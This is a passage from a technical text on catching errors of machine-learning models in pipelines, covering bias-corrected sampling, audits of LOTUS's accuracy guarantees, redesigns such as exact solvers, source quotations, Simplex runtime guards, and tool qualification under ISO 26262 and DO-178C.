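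The method works however bad the model is. If the true share is m and the model's average error is b, the first average is close to m + b and the second is close to b, so subtracting the second from the first leaves approximately m. The checked notes must be a random sample from the same population as the others, and the model must not have been trained or adjusted on them. A model adjusted on those 500 notes would make fewer errors there than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

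A bad model widens the margin. If the model marked notes by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be right on average, but the margin would be 5.9 points, and the service would get a narrower one by ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) removes this drawback by giving the model's marks less weight when they are less informative.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on seven problems, from protein structure to deforestation in the Amazon. In every one, treating the model's predictions as true gave an interval that did not contain the right answer. On the six problems where they counted labels, the corrected method needed 15% to 60% fewer labels than ordinary sampling to establish a finding. For example, it needed 189 labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms.

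The correction changes the total but not the individual notes. If the 10,000 notes are like the 500, about 640 are still marked wrong, and the 26% figure doesn't help a doctor who opens one of them.

It also applies only to the population that the sample came from, so each of the two newspapers in the example needs its own sample. The model overstated hostility by 8 points in one and 2 points in the other. A researcher who checked a mixed sample and subtracted the average error of 5 points from both would get 23% and 17%, and would still report a difference that doesn't exist.

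When errors are rare, the formula can make the interval too narrow. If the model errs on one note in 1,000, a sample of 500 contains no errors about 61% of the time. The estimated σ is then 0, so the formula adds no uncertainty for the correction, even though a sample of 500 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model to choose which items to label, reports intervals that contained the true value far too rarely on one data set. The paper attributes this to rare events and a limited number of labels. The exact calculation behind the 3/α rule is safer when errors are rare.

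### A guarantee that failed its audit

Some software does these calculations for its users and offers a guaranteed level of accuracy. LOTUS, which Patel, Jha and colleagues (2024) describe in *Semantic Operators*, lets people filter a database with a condition in ordinary language, such as "reviews that complain about late delivery". Running a strong model on every record is expensive, so a cheap model first gives each record a score. LOTUS accepts records above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong model. It sets the thresholds using a sample labelled by the strong model.

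The user sets a target for *precision*, the share of returned records that belong in the result, and for *recall*, the share of records belonging in the result that are returned. The user also sets an error budget, the permitted chance of missing either target. In 50 trials on one fact-checking data set, Patel and colleagues found that LOTUS missed its targets less often than the budget allowed. But even 50 trials with no failures would only bound the failure rate at about 6%, and only for that data set.

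Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, ran LOTUS 1,000 times on each of 42 benchmarks, with precision and recall targets of 95% and an allowed failure rate of 5%. LOTUS exceeded that rate on 38 benchmarks (90.5%), by more than chance could explain. On those 38, it missed a target in 86% of runs on average. The lower of precision and recall was typically 60%, and 19% in the worst case. A second system, ScaleDoc, exceeded the allowed failure rate on 27 of the 42 benchmarks, though it usually missed its target only narrowly.

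Marchant and colleagues were presenting a rival system and had rewritten part of LOTUS to make it faster, but neither fact easily explains failures this large. The published method and code contain several likely causes, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

LOTUS uses a fragile approximation that estimates uncertainty from how much the sampled results vary. If the five highest-scoring records in the sample all belong in the result, they don't vary, so the estimated uncertainty is zero and the threshold looks perfect. But by the exact calculation, five correct records out of five limit the error rate only to 45%.

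LOTUS also tries many lower thresholds without allowing for the number of attempts. If 20 thresholds are all slightly too loose and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Tests on a shared sample are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

The third is a mistake in the code. LOTUS samples more records with high scores to find the few that belong in the result, so the calculation must give those records less weight. The code for the upper threshold leaves the weights out, which can make precision look better than it is.

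ScaleDoc's code never uses the error budget, so a user who asks for 99% confidence gets the same thresholds as one who asks for 90%.

### Repairing the guarantee

Marchant and colleagues' system, ACTIS, handles multiple tests by running them in a fixed order, from the safest threshold to riskier ones, and stopping at the first failure. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many come after it. In the office's table, 0.99 passes and 0.95 fails, so the search stops there.

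ACTIS also solves the problem of the clerk who keeps extending the sample. One version uses a test that works like a bet. Suppose the target is 95% accuracy and a gambler starts with €1. The gambler's money grows by 2.6% for each correct record and halves for each wrong one. At 95% accuracy the gambler breaks even on average, and at any lower accuracy the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the money *ever* reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the gambler stops. So if it reaches €20, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above the target.

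This freedom requires more checking. The bet reaches €20 after 116 correct records in a row, and each wrong record adds about 27 to that number. A clerk who fixed the sample size in advance would need only 59 correct records. The default version of ACTIS uses a faster approximate test with added safeguards, such as an exact calculation that remains reliable after a run of early successes. When Marchant and colleagues removed the safeguards, that version exceeded a 5% budget in 3.6% of their test scenarios.

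With the safeguards in place, ACTIS never clearly exceeded its budget on any benchmark, and neither did an earlier system called BARGAIN. Both usually use the strong model more often than LOTUS does. The figures below are for one set of 10,000 reviews, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap model.

| Method | Records sent to the strong model |
|---|---|
| LOTUS | 7.4% |
| Lowest share that could meet the targets | 10.2% |
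| ACTIS | 32.8% |
| BARGAIN | 65.3% |

LOTUS used the strong model less than any thresholds that met the targets would have allowed, so part of its saving came from missing the targets. When a much weaker model scored the same reviews, ACTIS sent 98% of them to the strong model, so a method that meets its guarantee sometimes saves almost nothing.

### Who supplies the right answers

LOTUS and its audit count an answer as correct if it matches the strong model's answer. That model was GPT-5.6 Terra for 38 of the 42 benchmarks. A filter can meet its guarantee and still repeat all of the strong model's mistakes. Suppose a filter returns 1,000 records and the strong model would accept 950 of them. If the strong model is wrong about 10% of those 950, only 855 of them belong in the result. This may be acceptable to someone who would otherwise have used the strong model for everything, but the guarantee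 does not limit how many of the filter's answers are actually wrong.

People also make mistakes when they label a sample. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos missed 56% of the planted errors. If a clerk misses that share and finds no errors in a sample of 299, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.3%, not 1%. Similarly, if the clinicians who read the notes about falls missed half of the model's errors, the correction would be 2 points instead of 4, and the estimate would be 28%. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

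As with the hazard lists, the best protection is for the person to reach an answer before seeing the model's. This is slow, but the sample is small enough to make it practical for an office.

### When the result stops applying

An error rate estimated from a sample describes the kind of cases the sample came from. If a clinic starts to see different patients, or a supplier redesigns its invoices, last year's rate may no longer hold, and the model's own confidence is a poor warning. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models that return a set of possible answers, meant to include the right one a stated share of the time. After the changes that came with COVID-19, the worst-affected models returned smaller sets, which would normally indicate greater certainty, while the share that included the right answer fell sharply. General tests for changed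 data couldn't distinguish the harmful changes from the harmless ones. Heavy dependence on a single input was a better warning for one type of model, but a much weaker one for another.

More labels from the old cases may not help either. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies upright pictures of clothes and will also have to handle pictures turned by 20 degrees. Under the paper's assumptions about how much the two sets can differ, no number of labelled upright pictures was enough to estimate the errors as precisely as required, but labelling some of both kinds was.

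A new version of the model makes the old sample obsolete, even if the new version is better on average, because it may fail on different cases. An office that uses an outside provider's model should therefore find out whether the provider can change it without notice.

Checking a small sample every day helps catch changes that nobody announces. If a clerk checks 10 records a day and the error rate rises to 10%, the clerk has a 65% chance of finding an error on the first day. At a rate of 1%, the clerk has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within 30 days. That is slow, but the backup failure in Wu's system lasted twice as long.

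Errors can also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose 5% of an office's records come from handwritten forms, and the model misreads a fifth of those and nothing else. The overall error rate of 1% may look acceptable, but the rate for people who fill in forms by hand is 20%. A random sample of 299 records would contain only about 15 handwritten forms, too few to give a useful limit for that group. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data, where results can be good overall but poor for particular classes. It also proves that if the data can change in any way, labelled cases from before the change and any number of unlabelled cases from after it can't in general give efficient thresholds for each class.

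Sampling each important group separately solves this problem but requires checking many more records. To be 95% sure that one group's error rate is at most 1%, an office needs a sample of 299 records from that group with no errors. To be 95% sure about ten groups at once, it needs about 528 error-free records from each, or 5,280 in all, because with ten samples it is more likely that at least one will be error-free by chance. Someone also has to identify the groups first; otherwise the errors stay hidden in the average, as they did with the digit reader that failed on one smudged typeface.

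A one-off decision, such as approving Tan's wing spar, has no population to sample, so the engineer needs a check on the spar itself.

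## Redesigning a step so that its mistakes can be caught

If no adequate check exists for a step and a sample shows too many errors, the designer can change the step. Most of the redesigns below keep the model and change what it produces or what happens to its output, though none exposes every mistake.

| Redesign | Mistakes it exposes or prevents | Mistakes that stay silent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
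| An exact method finishes the model's work | Wrong solutions to the stated problem | A wrongly stated problem | Running the exact method |
| The model chooses from valid options | Impossible or forbidden outputs | A valid option that is wrong here | Writing and maintaining the options |
| The model points to its source | Invented sources and quotations | Real passages that don't support the claim, and omissions | Storing and reading the sources |
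| The model writes a program | Faults that review and tests find before use | Faults in cases nobody tried | Reviewing the program |
| The model may decline | Mistakes in cases that it recognises as doubtful | Confident mistakes | Someone's time for the declined cases |
| The pipeline keeps originals and delays irreversible acts | None, but people can still repair what they find | Whatever nobody finds in time | Storage and waiting |
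| A guard takes over in real time | Approaches to a limit that the guard can measure | Dangers that it can't measure | Needless interventions |
| A tool or a person does the step | All of the model's mistakes | Mistakes of the tool or person | The savings that the model offered |

### Let an exact method finish

Many engineering calculations reduce to solving Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the unknown list. In a structural analysis, A describes the object's stiffness, b lists the loads on it, and x lists how far each point moves.

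A model trained on earlier solutions can supply x directly, but then a wrong x looks just like a right one. It can instead supply a starting point for an *iterative solver*, a conventional program that improves a guess step by step. *FEVessel* (2026) does this for pressure vessels. The solver starts from the model's prediction and stops only when the *residual* is small enough. For a candidate solution x̂, the residual is

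r = b − Ax̂,

which measures how badly the candidate fails the equations. It takes only one multiplication by A, so a pipeline can calculate it for any proposed answer, whatever produced it.

A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error, however. Subtracting Ax̂ from both sides of Ax = b gives A(x − x̂) = r, so the error x − x̂ equals A⁻¹r, and

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖r‖.

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the list r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which the inverse of A can multiply a list's length.

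Consider two equations with two unknowns:

x₁ + x₂ = 2
x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2.0001

The solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Suppose a model proposes x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The first equation holds exactly and the second is off by 0.0001, so the residual is 0.0001. Yet both unknowns are wrong by 1, for an error of 1.41. The two equations are nearly the same, so they determine the sum of the unknowns well but barely constrain their difference. Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is about 20,000, so the formula gives an error bound of about 2. If the second equation were x₁ − x₂ = 0, ‖A⁻¹‖ would be 0.71, and the bound for the same residual would be 0.00007.

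Solvers usually divide the residual by the length of b, which gives 0.000035 here. A solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would therefore return the model's guess unchanged. To keep the error below 0.01, the residual before this division would have to be below 0.0000005. Unless someone estimates ‖A⁻¹‖ before choosing the tolerance, the exact method may not correct anything.

The relative gain in speed also shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. According to *FEVessel*, a better start saves the same number of iterations at any tolerance. If each iteration halves the residual, a start with 1% of the usual residual saves about 7 iterations. That is about half of the 13 needed to reduce the residual by a factor of 10,000, but about a quarter of the 27 needed for a factor of 100 million. *NOWS* (Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of up to 90% of computing time with the solver's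 guarantees intact.

Those guarantees are weaker for nonlinear equations. Meng, Zhao and Heinlein (2026), in *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods*, point out that Newton's method, a standard solver for such equations, can diverge from a poor starting point. The starting point can also determine which solution the solver finds. For x² = 4, Newton's method reaches 2 from a start of 3, but −2 from a start of −3, and both solutions have a residual of zero. If only the positive solution makes sense, the specification has to require x > 0. The pipeline also needs an iteration limit and a conventional starting point to fall back on.

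The residual test can't detect a wrong A or b. If a model reads the loads off a drawing and gets one wrong, the solver finds the exact answer for an object under different loads.

### Limit the model to valid choices

Compilers and databases use this design when a model picks among options that all give the right result. In other pipelines, every option may be valid in form but only one may be right. In the invoice office, for example, the model could choose a supplier from the office's register, and ordinary code could look up the bank account. The model could no longer misread or invent an account number, but it could still choose the wrong supplier. The model's options also need to include "none of these", or it will have to assign a new supplier's invoice to one already in the register.

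People write the rules that define a valid choice, and they can get them wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied software that controls who may open which records. In this design, a model grants or denies each request, and a small trusted program called a shield blocks any permission that a hand-written list prohibits. Engineers can prove that the shield enforces the list, but the proof doesn't cover whether the list matches the organisation's policy.

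Suppose one section of a hospital's policy says that only the treating doctor may read a record, and another lets auditors read it too. A prohibition based only on the first section would lock out the auditors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found this to be the usual mistake. Of 23 prohibitions that one of them wrote from explicit restrictions in public policies, 16 forbade something that the policy allowed. So did 63 of 109 that language models wrote. Without a check, the lists of prohibitions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the policies permit. Because the policies also existed as formal rules, a program could test every possible request and find all the faulty prohibitions.

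People who can't open their records will complain, so this fault is at least noticeable. The audit also found 12 prohibitions that match no request, which are harder to notice because they look like protection but block nothing. The shield has no effect on requests outside its list, so the model makes as many bad decisions on those requests as it would without a shield.

### Require a pointer to the source

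A pipeline can require the model to support each claim with an exact quotation and the name of the source document, because ordinary code can check whether the quotation appears there. Court filings show which mistakes this catches, because many lawyers have submitted briefs with citations that a model got wrong. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases, listed 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). The database distinguishes invented sources, false quotations and misrepresented sources. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case, it lists ten invented case citations, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

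Looking up each citation exposes invented sources. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers filed more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. False quotations can be caught by comparing the quoted text with the source. In an employment case, an appeals court found that nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief did not appear in any case (opinion reproduced in APTA, 2025).

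Neither test shows that a source supports the claim. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described a brief whose cited authorities were all genuine. The brief contained three invented quotations, which a text match would have caught. But it also claimed that the court had reversed a tougher sentencing decision in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. If the brief had included a genuine quotation from that case beside the false claim, the quotation would have passed the match.

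In a Delaware case, a correction made the mistakes harder to detect. The judge's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) recounts that opposing lawyers pointed out false quotations in a brief. The lawyer who signed it then filed a new version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. Matching quotations against the cited cases would have caught the mistakes in the first version, but not in the second, because there were no quotations left to match. A pipeline that checks quotations must therefore reject claims that have no quotation to support them.

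The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the firm already had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations. The failure was that nobody had compared the claims with the cited decisions. A rule about quotations can make that comparison easier but can't replace it.

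How much a match proves depends on where the source text comes from and how much of it is quoted. The program should fetch the document from a trusted library, because a model that supplies both the quotation and the source text can invent both. It should also require whole sentences, because the words "the defendant supervised others" would match a decision that says "there is no evidence that the defendant supervised others". The reviewer should then see the passage in context, next to the claim. Langham (2026) reports that one law firm now requires a copy of the court's opinion for every quotation. If reading each passage takes three minutes, checking a brief with 40 claims takes two hours.

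This reading is necessary even when the model has access to the sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still had error rates of 17% to 33%. Omissions also go undetected, because a brief that leaves out the one decision against it contains no false citation to find.

### Have the model write a program

If a task follows rules, the model can write a program for it instead of doing the task thousands of times. Suppose an office receives 50,000 electronic delivery notes a year in 40 layouts. If a model reads the notes, checking each reading takes a minute, or about 833 hours a year. If the model instead writes a short program for each layout, reviewing the 40 programs at three hours each takes 120 hours, and the programs give the same output for the same note every time.

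A model that reads each note separately makes scattered errors, whereas a faulty program repeats its error on every note that triggers it. A fault could affect all 1,250 notes in one layout, but a few test notes would then reveal it. The dangerous faults appear only in rare cases, such as a note with a negative quantity for returned goods. The program should stop when a note has a layout it wasn't written to handle, and the model should not be allowed to change the program without another review.

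The same approach works for questions about a database. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-SQL*, criticise systems in which a model reads the data and answers directly, because people can't easily verify or reproduce the answers. In their system, the model writes a query that mixes ordinary database operations with further calls to a model. One test question is how many pupils took an exam at schools in counties with more than 2 million people. The database contains the schools and their counties but not the populations, so the query calls a model to get each county's population. The database then selects the schools and adds up the pupils.

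A reader can see from the query that the answer depends on the model's population figures, and can compare those figures with a census. If the model had answered directly, the reader would have only a total. Lin and colleagues report that 93.3% of the generated queries were correct, so someone still has to read each query before relying on it. The system can replace some model calls with equivalent ordinary operations, but mistakes in the remaining calls will still go unnoticed unless someone checks their outputs.

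This redesign doesn't suit tasks such as reading a smudged scan or judging the tone of a letter, because nobody can write down the rules for doing them.

### Let the model decline

A form that requires a value for every field forces the model to guess when information is missing. If a patient never mentioned allergies, an AI scribe can only enter "no known allergies" or leave a blank that the software rejects. Adding a "not discussed" option makes a mistake less likely, because the scribe can mark the field as unanswered for the doctor to follow up.

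The model has to recognise the cases where it should decline, and often it can't. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a model learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so an unfamiliar input that differs in some other way looks familiar. For example, a model trained only on invoices in euros never had to learn to distinguish currencies, so it may read an invoice for 1,480 Swiss francs as €1,480 with full confidence. Ordinary code should test for known gaps like this one, here by checking the currency symbol separately.

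Engineers should also check that a system with an option to decline actually uses it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried to build access rules that would decide the clear requests and pass the others to a model. The obvious method is to generate many candidate rules, rank them and keep the best. With the two most common ways of ranking, all 24 rule sets they built this way contained only refusals, because most requests in these policies should be refused. A rule set like this never permits anything, and engineers can mistake that for caution.

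People then have to handle the declined cases. If a model reads 2,000 records a day and declines 5% of them, a clerk who needs two minutes for each declined record will spend more than three hours a day on them. If nobody has that time, the office will be tempted to make the model decline less often.

### Keep the originals and delay what can't be undone

An agent can hold its emails in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them, or write to a copy of a database that replaces the real one at night. These delays are useful only if a check finishes before the emails are sent or the copy replaces the real database.

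If the office keeps the originals for longer than faults stay hidden, it can still repair mistakes after the delay has passed. Storage is rarely the obstacle, since 2,000 scans a day at 200 kilobytes each take up less than 150 gigabytes a year. Privacy can be a better reason to delete originals, for instance recordings of medical visits. A clinic could delete each recording once a doctor has compared it with the note.

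### Guard a system that acts in real time

Some systems, such as self-driving cars, can't wait two days for a clerk's review the way a payment can. They can instead use *runtime assurance*, in which a simple monitor checks a learned component as it runs and intervenes before the component causes harm. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A learned controller normally controls the system. When the monitor detects that the system is approaching a limit, it switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

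*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such guards as a complement to testing and proof. Work done before release can't guarantee that a system will face only the situations its designers expected.

The design depends on a set of safe states in which the backup controller always has an action that keeps the system inside the set. The monitor must switch to the backup before the system leaves the set, because afterwards the backup may have no safe action left.

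For a car that avoids collisions by stopping, both conditions come down to distance. A car that travels at v metres per second, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a metres per second squared needs

v × t + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. With t = 0.5 and a = 6, that is about 26 metres at 54 km/h and 43 metres at 72 km/h. If the monitor detects obstacles reliably only within 30 metres, the car must stay below about 58 km/h. At higher speeds, even a perfect monitor and perfect brakes would act too late.

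Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a guard with this kind of backup on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. The guard blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the jet neared its limits. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human gave the commands in these tests, but this kind of guard doesn't depend on their source.

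Designers also have to choose how cautious the limits are. They can calculate the limits in advance for the worst conditions, which takes little computing power during operation but makes the guard intervene too often. Alternatively, the system can calculate the limits during operation for current conditions, but this may be too slow for a small on-board computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two by doing the computationally demanding analysis in advance and adjusting the result during operation. In three test runs, a vehicle stayed within a metre of its path, and the guard intervened briefly about once per run.

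Even the backup controller doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that checks during operation can replace that proof. They apply this to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the aircraft don't collide.

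### When the monitor depends on the model

A monitor that limits speed needs only a speedometer, but one that prevents collisions needs to detect what is on the road, which is the task given to the learned component. If the monitor uses that component's list of obstacles, it misses every obstacle the component misses.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, avoid this by giving the monitor an easier task. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in its way but not whether it is a truck or a pedestrian. Their monitor uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric method with no learned parts. They derive a condition under which the method always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x:

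y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The monitor is then certain to detect an obstacle 40 centimetres tall within 30 metres, and one 20 centimetres tall within 10 metres. For the car in the braking example, the first allows about 58 km/h and the second only about 30 km/h.

This covers the kind of failure that occurred in all four fatal crashes that Bansal and colleagues survey, where the software failed to detect something in the car's path or ignored it.

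In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested the guard in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
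| With the guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a guard that also uses the model's lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The guard prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for harmless obstacles because it had no lane data. With lane data from the model, it could ease off the accelerator instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane. Routes then took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

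Ten runs without a collision would by themselves only put an upper limit of 26% on the collision rate, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

Using the lane data brings part of the model into the trusted base. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard still protects against a missed obstacle if the lane data are right and neither function feeds the other. They do not let the guard use any output that the obstacle detector also relies on, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

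The protection is weaker if the lane data and the obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash half the time, a missed obstacle always causes one if there is no guard, and a lane error makes the guard that uses lane data fail half the time. When both fail, the chance of a crash is 100% without a guard, 50% with the original guard and 75% with the guard that uses lane data.

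The experiments assumed correct lanes, so how often that happens remains unknown. In the test, one neural network supplied both the lanes and the obstacles. The paper's definition counts the two as independent because neither feeds the other, but the same glare on the camera could cause errors in both.

The National Academies describe the same difficulty for systems that may operate only in certain conditions. A car approved for daylight and good weather needs a fog detector, and if that detector is a learned component, it will sometimes miss the fog. They advise acting cautiously under uncertainty. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and try again to identify it from closer. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance, but this approach doesn't help if the car hasn't detected the object at all.

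### Do the step without a model

Sometimes the best redesign is to remove the step. Many invoices start as data in the supplier's computer, are printed, and become data again when a model reads the scan. If the supplier also sends the data file, the office doesn't need a model to read the scan. Arranging this with suppliers may take months, but it removes a step that no model could make safe, because its mistakes go unnoticed.

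Where no such file exists, an established tool or a person can keep doing the work. That is sensible when a mistake would do serious harm, when the remaining mistakes would go unnoticed, and when a redesign would take more work than the model saves. If a clerk can type 3,000 invoice amounts a year at half a minute each, the model can save at most 25 hours a year, which is barely enough time to build and maintain a check.

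But the clerk also makes mistakes that no one notices, and the office may never have measured how often. Before rejecting the model, the office should compare a random sample of the clerk's entries with the scans.

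## What safety standards and regulators require

An office that pays invoices can decide for itself how many mistakes to tolerate. A company that makes brakes, aircraft or medicines must also satisfy standards and regulators. Most of the standards for software tools are older than language models, and engineers wrote them with compilers and test programs in mind. They turn on two questions, which Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, set out for ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles:

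1. Can a failure of the tool put a safety-related fault into the product?
2. Can a failure of the tool let such a fault go undetected?

A language model that writes code for a brake controller is a tool, like a compiler that can introduce a fault into the controller or a test program that can fail to reveal one. A model that runs inside the car is part of the product, and different guidance applies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to AI in the vehicle.

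### Cars: ISO 26262

A tool has *tool impact* TI1 if both answers are no, and TI2 otherwise. For a TI2 tool, engineers list the ways its output could be wrong and judge how likely the development process is to prevent or detect each one. This judgment gives the *tool error detection* level, which is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower. Impact and detection together determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL).

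| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing, because a higher level means that engineers need more evidence that the tool works. Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, explains that the TCL measures how much trust they need to place in the tool. They can use a TCL1 tool as it is, but they have to *qualify* a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, which means collecting evidence that it works, for instance by testing it extensively or assessing how its makers developed it. The evidence they need also depends on how dangerous a fault in the product would be, rated from ASIL A to ASIL D (for Automotive Safety Integrity Level).

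If several checks could catch the same error, the best of them counts. If the tool can make several kinds of error, the worst-detected kind counts. With TDᵢⱼ as the level of check j against error i, the level for the tool is

TD = maxᵢ minⱼ TDᵢⱼ.

So one kind of error that nobody can detect puts the tool at TCL3, however well the process catches the others.

### One coding assistant, classified twice

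Zinovyeva and colleagues built their coding assistant for the car-parts company AUMOVIO. One of their examples is a function, rated ASIL D, that must report an error when the engine speed is outside the range 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. If the assistant writes this function, its code goes into the car, so the assistant has impact TI2.

Wildmoser and colleagues give two ways to list what could go wrong with a tool. Engineers can go through the functions inside it, or they can go through its output with guide words such as "too few", "too many" and "wrong". Nobody can list the functions inside a language model, so only the guide words are practical here. For code, "too few" could mean that it lacks a test for missing data, "too many" that it also changes something no requirement mentions, and "wrong" that it has a limit of 60,000 instead of 6,000.

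In the first classification, the developer commits the assistant's code unchanged. In the second, other people and tools verify it. The levels are illustrative judgements.

| Possible error | No independent verification | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| No test for missing data | TD3 | TD1: an established code analyser, and a test with the data missing |
| Wrong limit | TD3 | TD1: an engineer's tests at 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001 |
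| Unwanted extra action | TD3 | TD2: a reviewer compares the code with the requirement |
| Result | TD3, so TCL3 | TD2, so TCL2 |

Verification helps a good deal, but the assistant still needs qualification because a reviewer could overlook the extra action. The team could remove that possibility by having a code analyser enforce a rule that the function may change only its own result. That row would then be rated TD1 and the assistant TCL1, with no change to the model.

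AUMOVIO's assistant has a tool called *verify*, which nine developers used more than its other tools in a two-week pilot. It would help with only some of the errors in the first row. Because it only matches patterns, it may detect that a test for missing data is absent, but it can't determine that 60,000 is the wrong limit. Zinovyeva and colleagues say production use also needs established analysers.

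The checks are also tools and need their own classification. In *ISO 26262*, a paper named after the standard, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a faulty compiler. The tests will probably reveal any damage it does to the product's code, but if it damages the test program, the tests may pass a faulty product. They also warn that two tools can share a fault, for instance when two compilers contain the same bought-in component. A language model that writes both the function and its tests creates the same risk, since it may put the same wrong value, 60,000, in both.

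Extra checks can save a lot of qualification work. Slotosch and colleagues analysed 37 tools that an automotive software project used in 136 ways, and found that 11 needed qualification. After the project added some checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, 10 of the 11 dropped to TCL1 and no longer needed qualification. The analysis took about two days per tool, and the paper assumes that qualifying one takes at least ten. However, Slotosch's company developed the software used for the analysis, and the paper doesn't report how many errors the added checks catch.

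The weak point of ISO 26262's scheme is that the levels TD1 to TD3 are judgements about the false-accept rate with no numbers attached. The people who assign the levels also save money if the judgement is favourable. In Ma and colleagues' audit of patches, tests accepted roughly half or more of the incorrect ones. A team that assigns TD1 to its tests without first planting errors may badly overestimate how many errors the tests catch.

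Urribarri, a safety engineer at Woven by Toyota, points out that some compiler bugs are hard to find by testing the compiled program, so the compiler itself must be trustworthy. Urribarri suggests, among other things, giving LLVM an option to check its transformations with Alive2, the equivalence checker. That would replace a judgement about tests with a proof for each transformation, at least for code that Alive2 can handle.

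### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the standard for aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 describes how to qualify the tools used to develop and verify that software. Three criteria distinguish tools that can insert an error from tools that can only miss one. The criterion a tool meets and the level of the software, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would have minor effects), determine the *tool qualification level*, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

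| Criterion | What a fault in the tool could do | Level A software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because the tool's output becomes part of the software on board | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the team also uses the tool's results to justify dropping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A model that writes flight-control code falls under criterion 1. A model that only looks for mistakes in code that people wrote falls under criterion 3, unless the team cuts back some other test because the model found nothing, in which case criterion 2 applies. The difference between criteria 2 and 3 is useful well outside aviation, because a partial check does the most harm when people stop doing something else because of it.

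Slotosch and colleagues note that these levels don't depend on whether a later step would detect the tool's error. The difference in strictness from ISO 26262 is smaller than this suggests, because DO-178C requires qualification only when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A team can therefore let an unqualified model draft flight-control code, provided the code goes through every review and test that a person's code would.

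### Other industries: IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

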